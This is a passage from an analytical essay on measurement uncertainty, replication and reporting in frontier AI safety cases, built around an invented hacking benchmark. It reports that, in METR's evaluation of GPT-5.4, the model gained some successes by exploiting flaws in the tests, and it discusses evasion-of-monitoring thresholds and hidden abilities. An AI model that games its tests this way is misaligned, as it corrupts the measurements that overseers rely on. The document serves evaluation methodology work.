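Automated graders show a similar pattern. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran four language-model judges on leaderboards that compare each model with a baseline. No model's overall win or loss changed and the top model stayed the same, but some models in the middle swapped places. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade the same medical answers again on another day. Individual verdicts changed, but the overall conclusions held. Far more repetition makes sense when a claim is about a single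 prompt. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated each data science prompt about 100 times and found instability that a single run misses.

A safety case has to establish which side of a limit the model is on, and rarely needs a ranking. A re-run is more useful for this when the score is close to the limit. On the invented benchmark, the highest passing score was 37%. A model that scored 36% would have a 38% chance of failing if the developer ran the same tasks again, compared with about 1% for a model that scored 27%.

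### New software and new tasks

In January, METR (2026) changed both the software and the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, and measured part of the effect of each change separately. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. With the old tasks and new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. In a task-by-task comparison of five models, only GPT-4o and o3 performed significantly better on one version of the software, in both cases the old one. METR suspects that the old software's prompts and tools drew out slightly more of their ability.

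Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. With both changes, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in individual horizons mainly to the tasks and to random noise, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

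A changed score on fresh items is hard to interpret, because the old items may have been an unlucky sample or the new ones may measure something else. An evaluator can tell these apart only by writing down, before making any new tasks, what kind of task the benchmark is supposed to sample. Using new versions of existing questions avoids some of this problem. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), four of the top ten models changed rank when the evaluation went from three versions of each mathematics problem to five, but going to ten changed little. Such variants can expose memorised answers, but they can't show whether the benchmark covers the right topics.

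Some errors can be corrected by reanalysing existing data, without running new tests. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the statistical model used to produce its time-horizon estimates. Correcting it lowered the estimates for recent AI models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those for older ones. Re-running every task would have left the mistake in place, because the new data would have been analysed with the same statistical model.

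### When two teams disagree

Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Both used the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap, and because Epoch averaged 16 runs, random variation in its answers can explain little of it. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it can't identify them because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. If a safety case had required this model to score below 60%, the model would have passed with Epoch's result and failed with Anthropic's.

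Anthropic did find the cause of another mismatch, between its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those on the official leaderboard. Its system immediately killed any task that exceeded its recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. That discrepancy led to the experiment with six memory settings. If Anthropic had compared only its own runs, the scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

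The service that hosts a model can also change its score. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers and found rate-limit errors, truncated answers and one provider that ignored the reasoning-effort setting. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Most of these faults lower the score, which is dangerous for an inability claim because the model looks less capable than it is.

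Rechecking a result can also lower the score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate was about 6 hours. A re-run with the same automatic scoring would probably have given close to 13 hours again.

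Two teams often agree. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight leading models, seven of them reported by the developers, and found no significant difference. The largest gap was 2.8 points. Epoch's statistical test was lenient, because its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points include variation from the choice of questions, and both teams used the same questions. Even so, gaps this small would matter only for a model very near its limit. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with a simple setup, so agreement is easier to reach than on an agent benchmark.

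### Tests across companies and governments

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own in-house evaluations on the other's public models. These tests were not replications, because neither company set out to reproduce a score the other had published. Both said they were not making precise comparisons.

The exercise revealed more about the tests than about any earlier score. OpenAI (2025) used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, with an automated grader. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark a tactful redirection as compliance. It made this error on every model, but more often on the Claude models. Another of OpenAI's tests was probably biased against OpenAI's own models, because human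 testers had found its prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI had designed the set to probe its own.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report the same problem with software in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic's main test harness was built for Claude and passed tool commands as plain text instead of through OpenAI's usual mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. A low score from an outside evaluator can therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that it is struggling with unfamiliar software, and anyone who cites the score in a safety case has to rule out the second explanation.

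OpenAI said that Anthropic's results reinforced its own finding that OpenAI's reasoning models are robust. When different tests lead to the same conclusion about a model, they support that conclusion but don't confirm any particular score, so the measured claims it relies on still need checking.

The national AI safety institutes have come closer to replication. In its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. This amounts to a re-implementation, though the aim was to compare methods and make the platforms work together. The second exercise was a new test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025).

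The third exercise, which Seah and colleagues report, had two parts. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information was again a new test, with tasks adapted from public benchmarks and translated into eight languages. In the cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU evaluators ran two open models on two existing benchmarks, with the same baseline settings and ten attempts per task. They used the baselines to make their setups consistent, then split the work of varying the temperature, token limit, prompts and tools. Seah and colleagues state that model capabilities were not the main focus, so the exercise doesn't verify any published score.

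The report also shows that repeated attempts can miss faults in the test itself. Uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But both models failed one task on all ten attempts, and the evaluators traced at least one of the failures to a file that the agent couldn't download from inside the test environment, though an ordinary browser could open it. Another task's instructions named a file that didn't exist, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, but someone had to read the transcripts to find the causes. The report contains a similar error. Its analysis finds that higher temperatures hurt Model E, but its list of key findings names Model F.

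### The argument for replicating first

The case for requiring replication before anyone relies on a result has four premises:

1. The safety case depends on the result.
2. A single run can mislead.
3. Replication would reveal the mistake.
4. Replication costs little compared with a wrong decision.

**The safety case depends on the result.** A long safety case cites dozens of results, and many of them hardly affect the decision, which is a good reason not to replicate them all. The developer can find the results that matter by assuming each one is false in turn and recalculating confidence in the top claim. A developer who says that its experts weigh all the evidence together and that no single score is decisive should be willing to state that it would make the same decision if the score had landed on the other side of the limit. If it can't, the case depends on that score.

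**A single run can mislead.** The studies of re-running give this premise mixed support, since rankings changed often but significant differences and overall conclusions mostly held. A single run of many tasks also contains enough information to calculate an interval that covers luck in both the answers and the choice of tasks. A developer who reports that interval hasn't misled anyone, which is a strong argument against routine re-running. But the interval can't cover the effect of a prompt, harness or memory limit that stayed the same throughout. The 10-point disagreement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more than three times the margin on Epoch's average. The premise is therefore much stronger for a single setup than for a single run.

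**Replication can miss a shared mistake.** Two teams can agree because they share a bias, which makes everyone more confident in a wrong answer. How much their agreement should count depends on the chance that the second team would have caught the error. In the earlier example, the assessor saw a 20% chance that the testers had missed a technique worth 10 points, which lowered confidence in the claim about hacking from 84% to 76%. If the same team repeats the test in the same way, it will miss the technique again, so agreement leaves the 20% unchanged. If an independent team would find the technique half the time and also gets a low score, the chance of a missed technique falls to 11% and confidence rises to 79%, before counting any gain in precision. A replication should therefore change the parts of the test that the assessor suspects, and the safety case should claim no credit for agreement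 on the rest.

Independence can conflict with good elicitation. OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on drawing out its models' full abilities and asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent. That makes an artificially low score less likely, but any fault in Codex would affect both the developer's result and the evaluator's. An evaluator should also run its own harness and, when the claim is that a model lacks an ability, cite the higher score.

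**Replication is a small burden compared with a wrong decision.** Most practical objections are to this premise, but it is usually true for an automated test. In one of Anthropic's cross-tests, an auditing agent made 50 investigations of each model at about half an hour apiece. A full repeat would therefore take about 25 hours per model if the investigations ran one after another, and much less if they ran in parallel. OpenAI found the evaluations fairly straightforward to run. Bowman and colleagues found that the exercise as a whole demanded a lot of coordination, and they expect releasing test materials to be a more scalable approach.

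Release schedules are short, and a second test may delay a launch. The guard-band calculation can show whether the delay is justified. If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe model, a 2% chance of stopping a dangerous release justifies a delay that does up to 38% as much harm as holding back a safe one. A week's delay will often do less harm than that. The developer can also prepare by testing earlier checkpoints and booking outside evaluators before the final model exists. If there is no time to replicate before launch, the developer should widen the guard band or restrict the release until the second result arrives.

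Human studies are much harder to repeat, and even first studies are scarce. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its new suite and estimated the rest. Nobody should routinely demand a second trial with dozens of experts. For a small fraction of the price, a second team can regrade the participants' work and redo the analysis. This would catch grading and calculation errors but not an unusual group of participants, so the margin has to allow for that possibility.

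Test items on weapons or hacking may have to stay secret, and publishing them would also let the answers leak into training data. Secrecy rules out replication by the public, but a government institute or a contracted evaluator can run the original items under an agreement or write private ones. Keeping the items secret is a poor reason to withhold the test settings, because an evaluator can usually disclose the harness, tools, budget, number of attempts and validity checks, all of which OpenAI asks for in its playbook, without revealing any test questions. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, reports that poor documentation limits the reproducibility of existing benchmarks, most of which are public.

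The model may also change before anyone can repeat the test. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old dataset, partly because some were no longer available. A developer can keep the tested version of its own model, with its settings and safeguards, until the review is over. If it then changes the model, it should repeat a fixed subset of the tasks on both versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a different score is due to the change or to noise.

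The argument for requiring replication holds for automated tests that the safety case depends on, provided the replication varies the suspected source of error. It gives little support to a rule that every benchmark must be run three times.

### Choosing what to replicate first

A developer with limited time can rank its results by the confidence it stands to lose:

priority = chance that the result is wrong × fall in top-claim confidence if it is

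For a threshold claim, the chance that the result is wrong depends on how close the score is to the limit, measured in full standard errors. Suppose the invented developer's top claim requires that the model's hacking ability is below its limit, that its ability to evade monitoring is below another limit, and that the monitoring works. Two independent tests support the monitoring claim, which fails only if both tests are wrong. Confidence in the top claim is then 84.4% × 97.7% × 99%, or 82%.

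| Result | Distance from limit | Chance it is wrong | Fall in top-claim confidence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking score | 1 standard error | 16% | 82 points | 12.7 |
| Evasion score | 2 standard errors | 2.3% | 82 points | 1.9 |
| Stronger monitoring test | Not a threshold claim | 5% | 16 points | 0.8 |
| Weaker monitoring test | Not a threshold claim | 20% | 3 points | 0.7 |

The hacking score is by far the highest priority for replication. Most of its error comes from the choice of tasks, so the developer should pay for new families of tasks, preferably written and run by another team. The weaker monitoring test is the most doubtful result in the table, but it has the lowest priority because the other test supports the same claim. If replication costs differ greatly, the developer can divide each result's priority by the cost of replicating it.

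The chance of being wrong should include suspected bias as well as noise. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that weak elicitation is hiding an evasion ability above the limit, the priority of the evasion score rises from 1.9 to about 9, close behind the hacking score. A re-run would then be nearly useless, and the developer would need testers who know other ways to elicit the ability.

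The developer should fix the ranking rule before seeing any scores, and average comparable results instead of keeping whichever one passes.

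## How to write measurement uncertainty into the argument

With the full standard error, the hypothetical developer's score has a 95% upper bound of 55%, above the 50% limit. But the safety case still reads: "The model solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks. Its hacking ability is therefore below the limit of 50%."

The developer could put the interval into the measured claim, argue separately that the measurement can be trusted, record the noise as a defeater, weaken the top claim, or drop the benchmark and rely on other evidence.

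### Where the doubt can go

The simplest option is to include the uncertainty in the measured claim. It could read, "The model solved 42 of 100 tasks, so the 95% upper bound on its ability is 55%." Any reader can then see that the result doesn't show the model's ability is below the limit, and the uncertainty stays with the score when somebody copies the claim into a summary. But the naive standard error would give a bound of 50.1%, and a reader couldn't tell from the same sentence that this bound leaves out error from the task families and the setup. The claim should therefore name the sources of error that the bound accounts for.

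Bloomfield and Rushby advise giving the measured claim its own argument when the author can't simply assert that a test delivers what the claim reports. For a benchmark, this argument would defend the grader, the harness, the choice of tasks and the calculation of the standard error. DeepMind's scheming safety case had no such step, and its reviewers objected. A separate argument gives reviewers something specific to challenge, and the developer can reuse much of it for other benchmarks run on the same harness. But a mistake in the reused part affects every result that relies on it, and a busy reader may skip the extra pages, so the interval should also stay in the measured claim.

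A defeater for the invented example might read, "Another set of tasks would have put the score over the limit." It is easy to write down such a doubt and then leave it unexamined, as DeepMind did with its noisy human baselines. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a leftover doubt only if the author shows that its risk is negligible, so the entry needs a test that would settle the doubt, a result that would count against the claim, and a date. This works well for a specific question, such as whether another harness raises the score by more than 3 points, but less well for sampling noise, which more data reduces and never eliminates. Somebody still has to decide how much noise is negligible, which is the same decision as choosing a guard band.

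If there is no time for more tests, the developer can make the weaker claim that the data support, "below 55%". But the 50% limit represents an apprentice's level, so a model at 54% could match an apprentice. The weaker claim therefore no longer supports the conclusion about cyber risk, and the developer has to support it in another way, for instance by releasing the model only to vetted users. The developer should not replace the number with a phrase like "unlikely to provide significant help", which is harder to refute than "below 50%" but no better supported.

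Dropping the benchmark makes sense when no feasible test could settle the question. For harms too rare to test, Kaur wants the developer to state that clean results can't certify the model and to name the other evidence it relies on. But that evidence can be just as uncertain, as Anthropic's employee survey showed, and often nobody has measured its noise. Kaur suggests calculating how much an interpretability finding, a trial with human users or a panel of experts can change an assessor's view, but has done this only for red-team tests. A developer that stops relying on a benchmark should still publish the result, because otherwise it could drop any benchmark on which its model did badly.

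These options work best together. Every measured claim should have an interval, and the results that decide the case should also have a measurement argument and a defeater with a test. Weakening the claim or dropping the benchmark is for cases where the necessary test is impossible or too slow.

### Inside the claim or outside it

The 55% bound is part of the measured claim, whereas the 84% is the assessor's confidence in the claim that the model is below the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a probability inside a claim from nuclear power, where the top claim sometimes includes a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when needed. The evidence and intermediate claims then need probabilities too, and each step must cite a theory for getting from one probability to the next.

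A probability inside a claim is easier to check than a degree of belief. Anyone with the task-by-task results and the developer's estimate of the setup error can recompute the 55%, whereas two assessors can disagree about a degree of belief without either making an arithmetic mistake. But calculating a probability requires a theory for every step, and for AI the later steps lack one. The developer can use statistics to estimate ability on tasks of that kind from the 42 solved tasks, but there is no accepted formula for getting from that ability to the chance that a data analyst with $1,000 breaks into a power grid. For that step and any after it, the assessor can only state a belief.

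A practical rule for benchmarks is to include in the claim any uncertainty the developer can estimate by repeating the test with different tasks or setups. This covers random variation in the model's answers, the choice of tasks and the spread between harnesses. Doubts that repetition can't reduce, such as whether the exercises resemble real hacking, belong outside the claim.

The assessor must count each source of doubt only once. The 84% already accounts for measurement noise, so multiplying it by 95% because the bound has "95% confidence" would count that noise twice.

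In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, reviewers check the logic before they calculate belief. The calculation can show that a claim the author treated as simply true or false should have contained a probability, so reviewers may have to return to the logic. The developer's original sentence about the 42% is such a claim.

### The dispute over numbers

Goemans and colleagues kept numbers out of their top claim to avoid suggesting false rigour. They concede that a limit in words leaves a lot of room for interpretation, but consider it the most honest choice for now. They also point out that how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement that depends on the system's benefits. A better standard error therefore can't determine how much risk to accept.

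The space shuttle Challenger disaster illustrates the danger of misplaced precision. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers had serious concerns about how the rocket's O-ring seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

The opposing view is that people ignore doubt when nobody attaches a number to it. Bloomfield and Rushby, citing the statistician David Spiegelhalter, give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which officials judged to have a "fair chance" of success. People understood the phrase differently, which contributed to the failure. The summary of Anthropic's survey likewise left out doubt that was present in the individual answers.

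Goemans and colleagues are more convincing about the top claim, since nobody can calculate the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack from a set of exercises. Their objection is much weaker at the bottom of the argument, where the score is already a number and a bare 42% suggests more precision than 42% with an upper bound of 55%. A safety case can therefore use numbers as long as a theory supports them and then switch to words, provided the author marks the switch and defines the words. For example, the author could state that "unlikely" means a probability below 20%.

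### What rules and guidance ask for

The most detailed official text is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026.

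The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires developers that sign it to define measurable risk tiers and to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for safeguards that fail, capability gains after the assessment, and weaknesses in the assessment itself, such as poor elicitation. It also has to allow for the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a developer would have to check how often its earlier claims that a model lacked a capability turned out to be wrong. The chapter sets no size for the margin and no method for calculating it, so on the invented benchmark a developer could try to defend a margin of 1 point or 13.

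Before release, the developer must give the AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks, with details of the margin. The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions arises, the developer must update the report. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. These rules come close to requiring a list of defeaters and an expiry date.

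The chapter also requires tests to be accurate in their own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Its glossary lists ways to show this, including large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and repeated runs under different conditions, but these are only examples. The list of test details for the report does not mention intervals or standard errors. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If one task in ten is faulty, five random samples will miss the problem 59% of the time.

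One rule that explicitly mentions measurement error reduces the requirements for models "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the older model's, within "a negligible margin of error". If the developer compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks with independent errors, the new model would score lower on all ten only about 1 time in 1,000, ignoring ties. A literal reading would therefore exclude nearly every equally capable model, while a generous allowance would let in more capable ones. The chapter also asks for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement errors, but gives no figure for either margin.

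*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. They don't have to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The decision to stop matters most for measurement noise, because every extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

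American guidance is less settled. NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026 and aims to encourage voluntary adoption. NIST's separate report on statistical models provides a method rather than a rule. The method mainly helps a safety case by requiring the evaluator to write down the statistical model, so a reviewer can see which sources of variance are missing.

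The network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to NIST's draft in its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). The network recommends using power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, making human baselines statistically robust, and checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. But the guidance is for third-party evaluators and excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help with the step from a score to a safety claim. It also excludes red-team tests and the special problems of testing agents, although safety cases rely heavily on both kinds of test.

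*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that almost all evaluations include uncertainty intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly gets a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. That interval assumes the questions are unrelated. If they came in families like those in the invented benchmark, it would widen to roughly 70% to 91%.

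ISED also asks evaluators to disclose any ties to the developer and how far people checked the automated grading. It accepts that evaluators must withhold dangerous material and many of the test questions, and suggests sharing more with governments and other trusted parties than with the public. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper aimed at a leading machine learning conference, would make the strength of a claim depend on what the developer shares and with whom. A developer could keep its hacking tasks secret, but it would have to make a weaker claim unless a trusted evaluator had examined them.

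### Reporting forms

Kaur offers a form for reporting clean red-team results, which the developer fills in for each model and each type of harm. Its 22 entries include the number of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how many answers the model gave to each prompt, and how closely related the prompts are. The developer also states the upper bound with and without an allowance for related prompts, the test's detection and false-alarm rates, and the strongest claim the result supports. The last entry is for harms that may be too rare for any feasible test.

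Stating the strongest supported claim may be the most useful of these. Suppose a developer is worried about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, and it tests 520 prompts without seeing a harmful output. The form would require it to write that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 174, rather than only that it "observed no harmful outputs". Readers could then see that the test can't rule out the feared rate.

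A developer already has the counts that the form requires but, contrary to Kaur's claim, not all the data. The detection rate requires a positive control, and Kaur concedes that the false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate. A developer should publish the rest of the data without waiting for these two rates.

For a threshold claim, the developer replaces the number of failures in the form with the number of solved tasks, and adds the limit, any error in the limit, and the spread between setups. As Kaur advises, the developer still calculates the exact interval from the actual counts and reports the allowance for related items separately.

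Experts in a 2026 consensus exercise agreed on 27 of 32 proposals for minimum evaluation practices. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents another reporting format, includes a systematic review of evaluation practices. The review's findings are the starting point for a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to find out where they agree. The review's stated limitations are that it relied on subjective judgement and may give too little weight to newer or marginal views.

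### The example rewritten

No rewording can make 42 out of 100 support the claim that the model's ability is below 50% with 95% confidence. Suppose, then, that the developer adds 300 tasks in 60 new families. It runs all 400 tasks once, with 80 tasks under each of five setups, and the model again solves 42%. The standard error is now 3.9 points, and the argument could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
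|---|---|
| Useful claim | The model's hacking ability is below 50%. |
| Measured claim | The model solved 168 of 400 tasks, or 42%. The 95% upper bound on its ability is 48.4%, allowing for luck in the answers, the choice of tasks and families, and differences between setups. |
| Side-claims | The tasks resemble real hacking. An apprentice would solve about half of them. The testers drew out the model's full ability. |
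| Defeater | The testers may have missed a technique that raises the score. An outside team will spend two weeks looking for one. If it succeeds, the developer will repeat all 400 tasks with that technique. |
| Replication condition | Before release, the outside team will run 100 fresh tasks in 20 new families with its own setup. The claim stands if the model solves no more than 53. |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the model or its tools change materially or a better elicitation technique appears. |

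The replication condition allows a score of 53%, which is over the limit, because the outside team's result has a standard error of about 8 points and should count for less than the developer's. If the model solved 53 of the new tasks, its total would be 221 of 500, and the upper bound would still be just under 50%. Pooling the results would be wrong if the outside team scored higher because it used a better technique, so the defeater has its own test.

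The assessor's confidence is a separate figure. With a flat prior, the new data make it 98% probable that the model is below the limit, up from 84%. A 20% chance that the testers missed a technique worth 10 points, as in the earlier example, lowers confidence to 84% again, cancelling the gain from the 300 extra tasks. If the outside team had an even chance of finding such a technique and didn't find one, confidence rises to 90%. If the assessor is also 95% sure of the other two side-claims together, the final figure is 86%. A decision-maker should see both the 48.4% bound and the 86%.

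The expiry date applies mainly to the side-claim about elicitation, because attackers may later find techniques that the testers didn't know. The model's result on that test, 168 tasks solved, won't change. When the date arrives, the developer should try new techniques before it considers re-running the old test.

### What would reverse the conclusion

A developer can calculate many of the conditions that would undermine its claim. For each feature of the rewritten example, the table shows what change would make the upper bound reach 50% if the others stayed the same.

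| Feature | In the argument | Claim fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 168 of 400 | 175 |
| Correlation within task families | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation between setups | 3 points | 7.2 points |
| Impossible tasks | None | 15 (three families) |
| Average gain from a missed technique | None | 1.6 points |
| Apprentices tested to set the limit | Limit treated as exact | 26 or fewer |
| Outside team's result | Not yet known | 54 of 100 |

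The apprentice row uses an assumed average of 50% for the people tested, with the same 15-point spread between individuals as before. Testing ten people, as the developer originally planned, would not be enough.

The claim would still hold if the noise estimates were badly off, for example if the correlation or the spread between setups were twice as high as the developer thought. Mistakes in the test itself are more dangerous. Impossible tasks would be enough to make the claim fail even if they made up less than 4% of the test, and in OpenAI's audit of a public coding benchmark, more than a quarter of the tasks were broken. The developer should next check that a person can solve the tasks the model failed, which may well cost less than writing new ones.

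*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a safety case should list its simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. The table also helps meet this requirement. Using a single correlation of 0.3 for every family is a simplification, but it is true enough here because the claim holds until the correlation is more than twice as high. The assumption that every task is solvable needs checking before it can be called true enough.

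Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether it matters. They applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them. In the robotics example, one such test would be to ask the person approving the release what happens to the claim if three task families turn out to be impossible.

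If one of these conditions came true, the developer could no longer make its claim. But it could conclude with the same confidence that the model is over the limit only if the model solved at least 226 of the 400 tasks.
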